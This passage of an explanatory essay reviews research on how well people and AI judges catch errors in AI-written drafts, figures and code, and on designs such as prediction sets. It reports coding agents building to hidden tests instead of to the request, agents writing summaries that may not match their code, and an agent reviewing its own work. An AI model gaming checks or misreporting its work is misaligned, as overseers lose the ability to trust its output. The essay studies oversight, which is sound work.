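|---|---|---|
| Suggested by the model | 2.21 | 34.0% |
| Listed by the user afterwards | 1.33 | 38.7% |

A perfect judge would have kept the relevant conditions and dropped the rest, raising the last figure to 100%. Users raised it by less than five points. If every condition they listed came from the model, they kept about 68% of the relevant suggestions and 56% of the others, a sensitivity of about 0.3.

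In 27–34% of conversations, depending on the model, no suggestion was relevant, but Bean and colleagues don't report separately what people did in those cases. People also saw the suggestions during a conversation rather than side by side, and could list as many as they liked. The study is therefore good evidence that laypeople sort medical suggestions badly, but weaker evidence about how often they reject a list that contains nothing right.

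When asked to explain their decisions, two users seemed to have treated the model like a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another user held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested, which gave that user a standard from outside the list.

Newer models would probably suggest better conditions and ask better questions, so people would see fewer bad lists. That alone wouldn't help them recognise the bad lists that remained.

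### Citations, length and confidence

When people can't judge what an answer says, they may go by how it looks. The largest recent body of evidence again comes from votes between two answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a public website to collect more than 12,000 votes on answers from models that search the web and cite what they find.

Voters favoured answers with more citations. All else equal, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival would win about 55% of the time. For a sample of 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Supporting citations and irrelevant ones each raised an answer's chances to about 57% by the same measure. Longer answers also did well, at about 58%.

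These are correlations, and nobody marked the answers as true or false. An answer with irrelevant sources may have been better in some other way. But if voters had been opening the links, irrelevant citations would probably have been much less correlated with votes than relevant ones.

Experts may be harder to impress with long answers and many citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, voters preferred citations that supported the text, and length mattered less. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 comparisons made by 102 researchers on that site. More citations slightly lowered an answer's chances, by 3.5 percentage points per standard deviation, while a wider spread of sources raised them by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by PhD-level annotators, answers whose citations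 didn't match their own reference list lost votes.

*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for literature reviews, where the number of citations had an "almost decisive" effect on votes when the two answers differed clearly. Expertise alone therefore doesn't determine how much citation counts sway voters. In the comparisons that Hou and colleagues studied, voters had access to the cited sources, so they could check the answers.

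Hou and colleagues studied what makes an answer win, so they had to leave out ties and votes that both answers were bad. This excluded the votes in which people made an absolute judgement and rejected both answers. A company that trains a model only on clear winners discards the same information.

Ties are hard to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of votes in which 30–40% of comparisons had no winner. Ties were more common for very easy questions and for highly objective ones, probably because both models gave the same answer, right or wrong.

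Tang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, which found that rankings based on a single overall score give too much weight to fluent style compared with factual correctness. In a related experiment, people answered quiz questions while a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for a particular answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the model misled people more often than the human persuaders did, even though the humans had a financial incentive. Most people still avoided the wrong answers. But they heard from only one persuader and could always choose another answer, whereas a set of letters with a shared flaw includes no unflawed option.

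### An analogy from police line-ups

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for decades in police line-ups, where a witness looks at several faces and the culprit may not be among them. The analogy is imperfect because a witness relies on memory, while a clerk can look up the shop's rules.

In an experiment described in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, Gary Wells showed some witnesses a line-up that included the culprit and others the same line-up without the culprit. Witnesses who would have recognised the culprit ought to have rejected the second line-up, but most people picked one of the remaining faces. Wells concluded that they had been choosing whoever in the line-up looked most like the culprit.

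Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund later showed that the result doesn't prove this. Their computer model produces the same pattern even though each simulated witness makes an absolute judgement, comparing each face with a fixed standard. If the standard is low enough, the next-best face passes it too. A clerk who always sends something may likewise be checking every letter against a standard that is too low.

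People seem to find it harder to notice that the right option is missing than that it is present. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* reanalysed data from published experiments and estimated the two abilities separately. Witnesses were usually quite good at detecting that the culprit was in the lineup and considerably worse at detecting that the culprit was absent.

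Face recognition software searches a database and gives a person a list of likely matches to check. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with a system for screening passport applications. Participants made errors on more than 50% of adult faces and more than 60% of children's. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students.

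*Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* describes a different kind of line-up that Wells and Rod Lindsay proposed. The witness sees one face at a time and says yes or no before seeing the next, so they can't pick the closest face from a row. The equivalent in the furniture shop would be to show the clerk one letter and ask whether it is fit to send.

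## How well people catch errors in a single AI draft

People can approve a bad draft even when it is the only one they see. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time. A survey can't show how many errors these checks catch, so to measure that, researchers have to plant errors in drafts and count how many go unnoticed.

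### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

More than 100 health systems give clinicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients' online messages. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 simulated messages. Each message came with an AI draft that the doctors could edit before "sending" it, and four of the drafts contained errors.

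Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four flawed drafts. One had a typo in a medication's name, and one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. Another missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave general advice on stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

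On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so in roughly another quarter of cases a doctor edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as evidence of checking would count those cases as checked even though the error remained.

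The doctors missed the dangerous errors about as often as the typo. If at least 13 doctors missed each error and the average was about 13, no error can have been much easier to catch than the others. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that doctors in the same experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

A second AI would not easily have caught the missed errors. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers score pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The reviewers gave the flawed note the lower score in 79–94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

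After the task, 75% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% that they were trustworthy. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a hospital that asked these doctors whether the tool was safe would have learned little about the errors they had just left in the drafts.

The experiment produced only 80 judgements (20 doctors, four errors each), so sampling error alone could move the two-thirds figure by about 10 percentage points either way. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the doctors less careful. All the doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own.

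### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger test with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table was paired with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which were paired with a wrong figure.

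| What was wrong with the figure | How often people caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

People caught most errors that they could see by comparing the figure with the table, but they missed most of those that required understanding the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In the furniture shop, the wrong 14-day deadline is the second kind of error, because the letter looks normal to a clerk who isn't thinking of the 30-day rule.

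Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught small slips far more often than the doctors caught a typo, probably because their task was narrower. They were asked one question about one number, while the doctors had to look for any kind of error anywhere in a message and also answer a patient.

Overall, participants judged about 67% of the figures correctly. Someone who called every figure wrong without reading the tables would have scored 57%.

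Beck and colleagues also varied three things at random. One was that half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they called a figure wrong. These participants flagged fewer figures and missed more errors. The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *Bias in the Loop* leaves out that they also rejected fewer correct figures and were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%). In signal detection terms, the extra typing seems to have raised their criterion for objecting without making them worse at telling right from wrong. That can still do net harm if a missed error is worse than a false alarm.

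The other two changes made no meaningful difference. It didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so an early run of errors did not make people more careful. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. Perhaps the bonus was too small, or people were already trying and didn't understand the harder tables.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they rejected more correct figures. Participants who had not taken the survey performed about as well as the AI enthusiasts. Scepticism can't be randomly assigned, so the difference may come from other traits, such as how carefully sceptical people read a table.

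Knowing how an AI tool works may not help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested faulty grammar. Those with a structural understanding of the assistant (how it works inside) accepted more faulty suggestions than those with a functional one (what it does for the user). The researchers suggest that the first group paid more attention to content than to surface errors. The analysis was exploratory, so it provides tentative evidence at most.

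Experts also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct ratings. These rates give a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7, meaning the experts could tell good ratings from bad ones to some extent but leaned toward accepting what the AI gave them. They also often failed to act on their doubts. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% when it was right.

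### Wrong advice and good averages

Doctors were following wrong machine advice before language models wrote their messages. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and the radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong. In another trial, even physicians trained in AI literacy followed a model's errors. Sánchez (2026) reviews these and similar experiments in *Augmentation or erosion?* and grades the evidence as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect, because it comes from single or limited studies.

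People can be poor at catching an AI's errors and still do better with it than without it. Sánchez also describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 participants. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. If the AI is right often enough, its good advice outweighs the harm from the bad advice that people miss.

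The balance reverses when the AI is usually wrong. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reports figures from an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately gave business consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly.

| Consultants' help | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% |

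This experiment has the comparison group that the study of doctors lacked. Most consultants who worked without GPT-4 did the task correctly. Those who used it finished sooner but were wrong more often, and those who had also learned about prompting did worst.

### What clinicians do with drafts at work

In real hospitals, clinicians turn down most drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. Clinicians could start each reply from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. They started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but usually replaced nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a tenth or more of the draft's wording.

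Those replies took about as long as the ones started from a blank page, with medians of 153 and 157 seconds. Clinicians who kept much of the draft spent 14 seconds less on writing but took 19 seconds longer to begin, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the message.

Use was lower still in American pilots. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists three in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the pilot with 17.5%, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both figures are shares of all the drafts, that is about one in seven of the drafts they used.

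Clinicians at work often ignore drafts that look unhelpful, since doing so takes no extra effort. The figures from clinical practice don't count errors, though they look much safer than the experiment in which at least 35% of doctors sent faulty drafts untouched. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues read the editing in their study as a sign of safe use, but the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study often edited a faulty draft without removing the fault. Clinicians may also reject drafts for their tone or length and keep those that read smoothly, whether or not they are correct.

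Doctors edit less when the AI writes up a visit for the medical record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports how much doctors edited 960 such notes. They typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another.

Notes of this kind need checking. Fox and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial products in which 31.3% of 565 notes contained at least one verified failure. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. A doctor who took part in the call would recognize this error at once, but only if she read that part of the note.

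### Why checking falls as drafts improve

Most of the drafts that doctors saw in the study by Biro and colleagues were fine, and the researchers suspected that this had made the doctors less vigilant. Reading less closely can also be a sensible choice, and Lijo's model calculates how much checking is worth the time.

Let *q* be the share of drafts with a flaw and κ the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. Finding one costs R minutes for the repair, while missing one costs *c* minutes later on. At the start, each minute of checking has a chance of about *q*/κ of turning up a flaw, which saves *c* − R minutes. The minute is worth spending only if the expected saving is more than a minute, so checking doesn't pay at all when *q* is below

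*q*† = κ/(*c* − R).

Above that threshold, the chance that an undiscovered flaw remains shrinks as the reader keeps reading, and she should stop when it reaches *q*†. If the chance of still missing a flaw falls exponentially with time, she should stop after κ · ln(*q*/*q*†) minutes.

In the furniture shop, suppose a flaw takes 2 minutes to find and 1 minute to fix, but leads to 41 minutes of phone calls if it goes out. Fixing it beforehand saves 40 minutes, so the threshold is 2/40, or 5%.

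| Drafts with a flaw | Best checking time per letter | Flaws caught | Letters sent with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.2 minutes | 88% | 5% |
| 20% | 2.8 minutes | 75% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.4 minutes | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | None | None | 5% |
| 2% | None | None | 2% |

If the shop replaced its model with one that makes an eighth as many errors, its customers would still receive the same number of wrong letters. The only gain would be the time the clerk saves by checking less. Customers would benefit only if the error rate fell below 5%, by which point she would have stopped checking altogether.

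A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove carelessness. But the doctors are hard to defend on these grounds, because missing a case of ketoacidosis is so dangerous that, with a real patient, even a very small chance of an error would justify checking.

The calculation also assumes that the clerk knows the error rate. If she believes it is 2% when it is 20%, she won't check, and a fifth of her letters will go out with a flaw. She will save about 3 minutes per letter but cause the shop about 6 extra minutes of trouble per letter later. A manager who looks only at how fast she works will think the tool is a success. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of drafts are flawed, the shop would have to check 59 of them thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

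Lijo tested the theory on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer, a Claude model, received short briefs with nine financial figures and could look up each figure in company filings. Under its instructions, a lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error wasted 10 hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

The model predicts that reviewers will gradually check less as drafts improve. The AI reviewer instead looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them in 96% of reviews. When Lijo told it that 2% of briefs had an error, it checked no figures in three out of four reviews, but it always checked all nine when the stated rate was 10% or higher.

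As the theory predicts, false confidence led the reviewer, a program, to miss errors. When Lijo told it that 3% of briefs had an error, though the true rate was 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. When it knew the true rate, no wrong figures got through. It corrected every wrong figure whose line it looked up, so it missed errors only when it didn't look. Because the program followed the costs in its instructions, its results are weak evidence of how a tired clerk would behave, and nobody has yet tested whether people also stop checking all at once.

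### One draft or several

No published experiment seems to have planted the same flaws in AI drafts, given some people one draft and others several, and counted how many flawed drafts each group accepted. The comparison that matters most for this kind of oversight therefore rests on calculation and on experiments that each cover part of it.

With more options, the main change is that people spend less time on each one. In Buschek and colleagues' email study, people who picked from six phrases spent an average of less than a second on each. Participants also edited a smaller share of the phrases they took from longer lists.

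Suppose the clerk has one minute per request and takes a minute on average to find a flaw. With one letter, she notices a flaw 63% of the time. With three letters and 20 seconds for each, she notices a flaw in any given letter 28% of the time. Suppose also that a fifth of the letters are flawed, independently of one another, and that she sends one in which she noticed no flaw. Going from one letter to three then raises the share of sent letters that are flawed from about 8% to 15%.

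Comparing the letters could make up for this, because a disagreement between them may prompt her to look up the rule. In this example, comparing them would have to raise her chance of noticing a flaw from 28% back to 63% to make three letters as safe as one.

There is some evidence that contradictions make readers more cautious. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a chatbot's prepared responses. An explanation made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. But when the explanation for a wrong answer contradicted itself, people relied on the answer less than when there was no explanation. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions, and each contradiction was within a single response, so readers could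 come across it without comparing two texts.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* comes closer to a choice among candidates. People saw the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation, on 191 questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right but only 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. The second answer thus did little to help people avoid the AI's mistakes. Since no group saw just one answer, the experiment can't show whether the second made people better or worse at spotting errors.

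If all three letters give the wrong 14-day deadline, comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The clerk gets three chances to read the wrong sentence, but if three short looks are as good as one long one, she notices the error 63% of the time, the same as with a single letter. Time spent deciding which greeting sounds friendlier lowers that figure, to 39% if such comparisons take half her minute. If she does notice the error, she must also be willing to refuse all three letters or correct the one she picks. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment with date patterns, most people picked one of four wrong options even though "none is correct" was on the list.

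## Choosing among programs and other work too long to read

A clerk can read three letters in a couple of minutes, but a programmer often can't read all the programs she has to choose among. Suppose the furniture shop asks a coding agent for a new returns system and gets four versions. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild large parts of real projects, and the original code for those parts averaged 4,120 lines. At an assumed pace of 400 lines an hour, reading four versions of that length would take 41 hours, so the shop's programmer will have to base her choice on something other than the code.

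### What the tools show

In OpenAI's Codex, every attempt at a task starts from the same clean copy of the project, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026). The user can view the diff for each attempt, a list of the lines it adds and removes, and apply the one she prefers. OpenAI's *o3 o4 mini codex system card addendum* says that Codex can also run tests and that OpenAI trained it to cite logs and files as evidence of what it did.

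Cursor users review the different approaches and click "Apply All" on the one they want, according to a reply in the forum thread *What's the point of multiple agents?* If the task is to build a website, they can preview the pages before choosing, as AI Engineer reports from a 2026 talk on Cursor's design. The agency Digital Applied writes that Cursor also recommends the best run, but Cursor's own instructions for "best-of-n" don't mention this.

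Emdash, a tool for running several coding agents side by side, counts the files and lines each agent changed. Emdash's *best of n* suggests starting with two or three agents because more than that "gets hard to compare".

### Signs that stand in for reading

Test results, summaries and previews are all *proxies*, signs of quality that stand in for reading the work itself.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Several developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct or assumed that an agent had followed its plan, while others skimmed. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and another trusted a result more when two agents agreed on it. One developer, however, read and approved every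 line. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness.

| Proxy | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | Broken behaviour that a test covers | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Short summary | A missing part or an unwanted approach | Faults the agent missed, or code that doesn't match the summary |
| AI judge's ranking | Faults in the code that the judge recognises | Faults the judge overlooks, and whether the winner is good enough |
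| Visible demo | Crashes, wrong layout and missing features in the steps someone tries | Rare inputs, attacks, and code that will be hard to change |

Tests are more useful when someone other than the agent decides what to test. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, warns that code which writes and reads its own data can be consistent with itself and still be wrong. Starting the whole system exposed defects that none of the narrower tests had covered, so a demo can reveal defects that many passing tests miss.

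Agents may also try to pass the tests rather than do what was requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents rebuilt a software library while 222 hidden tests checked its behaviour through a demo application. The paper concludes in its subtitle that "Coding Agents Deliver What You Check, Not What You Requested".

A summary has a similar weakness, because the agent usually writes it. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed would glance at the summary to see that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said". This check can expose a contradiction between the summary and the code, but not a mistake that appears in both.

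### Two programs that pass the same tests

One of Wu and colleagues' tasks shows how a security hole gets past these proxies. Agents had to write the part of a Java program that imports uploaded archives. The instructions said to parse each entry as YAML, a text format for data, and didn't mention security.

The model Kimi K3 wrote a 207-line program and tested it with 27 checks. It found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and ended with 33 checks. The program then passed all 14 of the researchers' hidden functional tests, as did one written by Claude Fable 5.

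Kimi K3 used the YAML reader's default setting, which follows tags in the uploaded file that specify what kinds of object to create. An attacker can abuse such tags, in the worst case to run commands on the server. Claude Fable 5 used a restricted reader that ignores them. Kimi K3's program failed all four hidden security tests, and Claude Fable 5's passed.

Both programs would look the same in a demo with an ordinary archive, and the summary "parses each entry as YAML" would be true of both. A programmer who compared the code would find that the programs set up their readers differently, but would still need to know why that matters.

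Wu and colleagues gave 450 such tasks to six leading models. About three quarters of the programs that passed the functional tests failed the security tests (calculated from their results). Their results also show how much choosing among the six models' programs could help.

| How someone picks from the six programs | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|
| At random | About 21% |
| Always the strongest model's | 25.1% |
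| By recognising every fault | 44.0% |

For the other 56% of tasks, no model wrote a program that was both working and secure, so even a perfect judge could not have picked one. Adding one sentence to the request asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on a single attempt from 24.7% to 46.2%. This is slightly higher than the 44% a perfect judge could get by choosing among all six models' programs without that sentence.

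The researchers built every task around a known vulnerability, so ordinary code should contain fewer holes than this.

### What an AI judge's ranking is worth

An AI judge can read all four versions of the returns system in minutes. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) measured how well such a judge picks. An agent explored each project and wrote a checklist for the requested change. A model then scored 16 attempts against the checklist, and the researchers ran tests to see whether the top-scoring attempt had solved the problem.

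| Pick from 16 attempts | Weaker coding model | Stronger coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| AI judge's favourite | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The judge achieved more than half of the possible gain with both models. Someone who always confirmed its top choice would have accepted a failed attempt on 59% of tasks with the weaker model and 46% with the stronger one. In most of these cases, all 16 attempts had failed (49% and 34% of all tasks), so the right response was to reject the whole set. Switching to a different attempt could have rescued only about 11% of tasks with either model. A person checking the judge's work therefore has more to gain from asking whether its top choice is good enough than from rereading the other attempts.

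A judge's general accuracy can also mislead, because a judge whose scores track quality well over many requests may still choose poorly among the candidates for one request. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same top score, its scores reflect that the request was easy, but its pick is random, with an average quality of 0.74.

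Choosing is harder when there are more options or each one is longer. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges on research agents, which gather evidence through many steps. The judges were less accurate at finding the one sound result among several flawed ones than at scoring a single pair. Accuracy fell most when they judged the agents' whole working process.

Judges also differ widely in strictness. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty versions, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. A judge that is equally harsh on every version may still rank them well, but it is a poor guide to whether the programmer should reject them all.

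Some of the judges' mistakes are like those a person makes in a hurry. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), an AI checker used the names of unfamiliar functions to guess what they did, and it sometimes found a difference between two code changes but wrongly treated it as irrelevant.

### How developers accept agents' code

Most evidence on what developers do with agents' code comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept ("merge") or reject. The maintainers are judging a single change rather than choosing among rival versions.

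Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests vary widely. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that maintainers accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of people's. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 83% for Codex but 45% for GitHub Copilot, while *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports 55.0% for Copilot.

A rejection is often weak evidence about the code's quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,799 pull requests from AI agents, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. Maintainers had rejected 37% of them. The researchers read 353 of the rejected requests to look for the reason.

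| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent's change visibly failed, for example in a test | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an abandoned request | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

If the sample is representative, maintainers rejected about 13% of all these pull requests for a visible fault. The share could be as high as about 25% if every unexplained rejection was also for a visible fault. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) similarly traced only 22% of 600 rejections to the code, and many of the others never got a meaningful human review.

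Acceptances are just as hard to interpret. In Peralta and colleagues' sample of 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% had no visible request for changes and no correction by a reviewer. The reviewers may have read them closely and found nothing to fix, or they may have looked only at the test results.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make programs faster, suggests that habit plays a part in what maintainers accept. The odds that a project would accept an agent's pull request rose by 30% for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share it had accepted in the past. The Copilot fixes that maintainers accepted without comment had similar descriptions to those they rejected without comment, and were about the same size. Projects with a high acceptance rate may also get better code from their agents, so these results don't prove that their maintainers are careless.

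*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that developers at one company followed AI-labelled changes with a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than other changes. They also followed them with a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been doing more work in general rather than more repairs in particular. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence is weak because the company's records don't show which change caused the bug being fixed.

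### What people and AI reviewers look for

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviewers in 278,790 code review conversations. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments pointed out defects or proposed improvements. Human reviewers did this too, but 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% of their comments on agent-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why a line had been removed. Developers adopted 56.5% of the changes suggested by people and 16.6% of those suggested by AI reviewers. Some of the gap may reflect politeness or trust rather than the quality of the suggestions.

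The difference is larger for the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found that 24.6% of human comments on these files were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of AI comments. Formatting and structure made up 19.0% of AI comments and 2.8% of human ones. Three AI reviewers given the same files each raised only 1.3–3.9% of the concerns that people had raised. Together, the three raised 6.9%.

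These files are an extreme case because no test can show whether a written rule is needed. For ordinary code, Yang and colleagues cite evaluations in which individual tools found 20–32% of the concerns that human reviewers raised in one benchmark and over 70% in another.

People seem to pay particular attention to whether the work suits its purpose. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, studied 172 occasions when first-year software students reported stepping in to deal with an AI's output. The output didn't suit the task in 74.4% of them and contained an error in 16.9%. For the returns system, an AI reviewer might flag a confusing variable name, while the programmer asks why the system makes customers print a form.

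### Confirming the top candidate

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 developers, 82% had used AI for code review, and 25% reported using it to decide which changes deserved their attention.

If the programmer opens only the version of the returns system that an AI judge ranked first, she is approving the judge's selection, even if a log records "chosen by a human from four candidates".

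The case for letting the AI judge go first is that it makes better use of the user's time. Suppose the top version has ten flaws spread evenly over 4,000 lines. If she reads 400 lines an hour and spots every flaw she reads, she finds one an hour. If the AI judge instead marks 20 passages, six of which contain a flaw, and she takes three minutes to check each passage, she finds six in an hour. Even if only one mark in six were right, she would find about three.

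In experiments, AI tools have both shortened and lengthened code reviews. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports a trial with more than 200 engineers in which a company's own AI reviewer shortened reviews. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers took 5.5% longer when shown AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes as well. The slowdown disappeared when the tool showed reviewers the fixes only if they asked.

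The case against this is that the programmer and the judge may miss the same flaws. If each misses 30% of the flaws and their misses are unrelated, 9% get past both. If she looks only where the judge points, she also misses the 30% that the judge missed, however carefully she reads.

The judge may also miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code. A model that doesn't account for who might upload a file could write the unsafe YAML reader and then approve it. The research on multiple-choice questions found that different companies' models often give the same wrong answers, so using a judge from another company reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

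In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether adding a different reviewer catches more errors, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by a Claude model and containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. That pairing wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The errors were also planted, so they weren't necessarily ones that the writing model would make and then overlook.

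In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, AI reviewers started about 155,000 conversations, but only 928 of these concerned code written by an agent. In 94% of those 928, the agent was reviewing its own work.

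## Designs that make the choice a better check

A *prediction set* is a short list of possible answers, built to guarantee that the right answer is on it in a chosen share of cases, such as 95%. This share is the list's *coverage*. An AI judge's ranking has no similar guarantee about how often a good option is near the top. Of the ways to make a choice among options safer, prediction sets have the best-developed theory, and researchers have tested them on thousands of people.

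### How a list gets its guarantee

Suppose the furniture shop sorts each complaint into one of 16 types, such as "torn cover" or "missing part". A classifier, a program that assigns labels, gives each type a probability. *Conformal prediction* turns these probabilities into lists with a guaranteed coverage. For 95%, the shop would proceed like this:

1. It sets aside 99 past complaints whose correct type the staff know and which played no part in training the classifier.
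2. It gives each complaint a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct type. A score near 1 means that the classifier had almost ruled out the right answer.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th as the threshold. Suppose this is 0.92.
4. For each new complaint, it lists every type with a score of 0.92 or less, which means every type with a probability of at least 8%.

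A complaint about a ripped seam might get a list with only "torn cover" on it, while a complaint that reads "this is not what I expected" might get a list of seven types. The clerk can tell from the list's length how uncertain the classification is.

The guarantee rests on a short argument. If the new complaint comes from the same stream as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct type is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when the shop sorts all 100 scores. In 95 of those places it is at or below the threshold, which puts the correct type on the list. With *n* held-out cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, give the result as

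1 − α ≤ P(right label on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

The classifier doesn't have to be good for this to hold. A poor one just produces longer lists.

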